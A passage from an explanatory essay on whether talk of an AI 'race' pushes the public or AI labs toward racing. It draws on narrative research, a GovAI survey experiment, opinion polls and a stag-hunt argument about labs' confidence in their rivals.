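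Bengio, Russell and Amodei talk about a race because they want it to slow down, but they may still be spreading the idea that AI development is one. For *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), Daniel Stone examined 300,000 words about AI from politicians, companies, campaigners and the public in Europe, Britain and the United States. He found that industry speakers consistently described a race, often alongside car metaphors. A race implies that the prize is worth winning, and that rules are there to keep the contest fair rather than to decide whether it should happen. Campaigners more often spoke of a war without naming an enemy. Stone thinks the public then imagines a foreign enemy, which makes backing a national champion sound sensible. His evidence comes from texts and online comments, so it can't show that the campaigners' words caused anyone to think this.

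The best reply is that the labs are obviously racing, and nobody can negotiate an end to a race without mentioning it. There is also some evidence that a warning can reduce support for racing. In an experiment published in 2019, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told every participant that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read a quotation from Musk about the risk of a catastrophic war, and their agreement that America should invest more in military AI fell by 27%. Neither a message urging America to stay ahead nor a plea from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone had a clear effect. But Musk's warning didn't noticeably raise support for cooperating with China. And because every participant was told about the race, the experiment can't show how that news alone affects people's views.

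Americans seem able to support both leading in AI and slowing it down. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 for importance. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Talk of a race hasn't made the public unwilling to slow down. It may matter more to the few people who decide how fast to develop AI, because they have to guess what their rivals will do.

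Talk of a race can change what labs do if they are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, a lab would slow down only if it was at least 48% confident that its rival would too. A warning that lowered its confidence from 60% to 40% would lead it to race instead, even if the warning was entirely true.

A warning can avoid this by separating what rivals are doing from what they would do under an agreement. A lab can be told both that its rivals are racing and that they would rather stop. It is more damaging to claim that they will carry on regardless, as Amodei implied when he told the Judiciary Committee that others were driving progress and were "not likely to slow down anytime soon".
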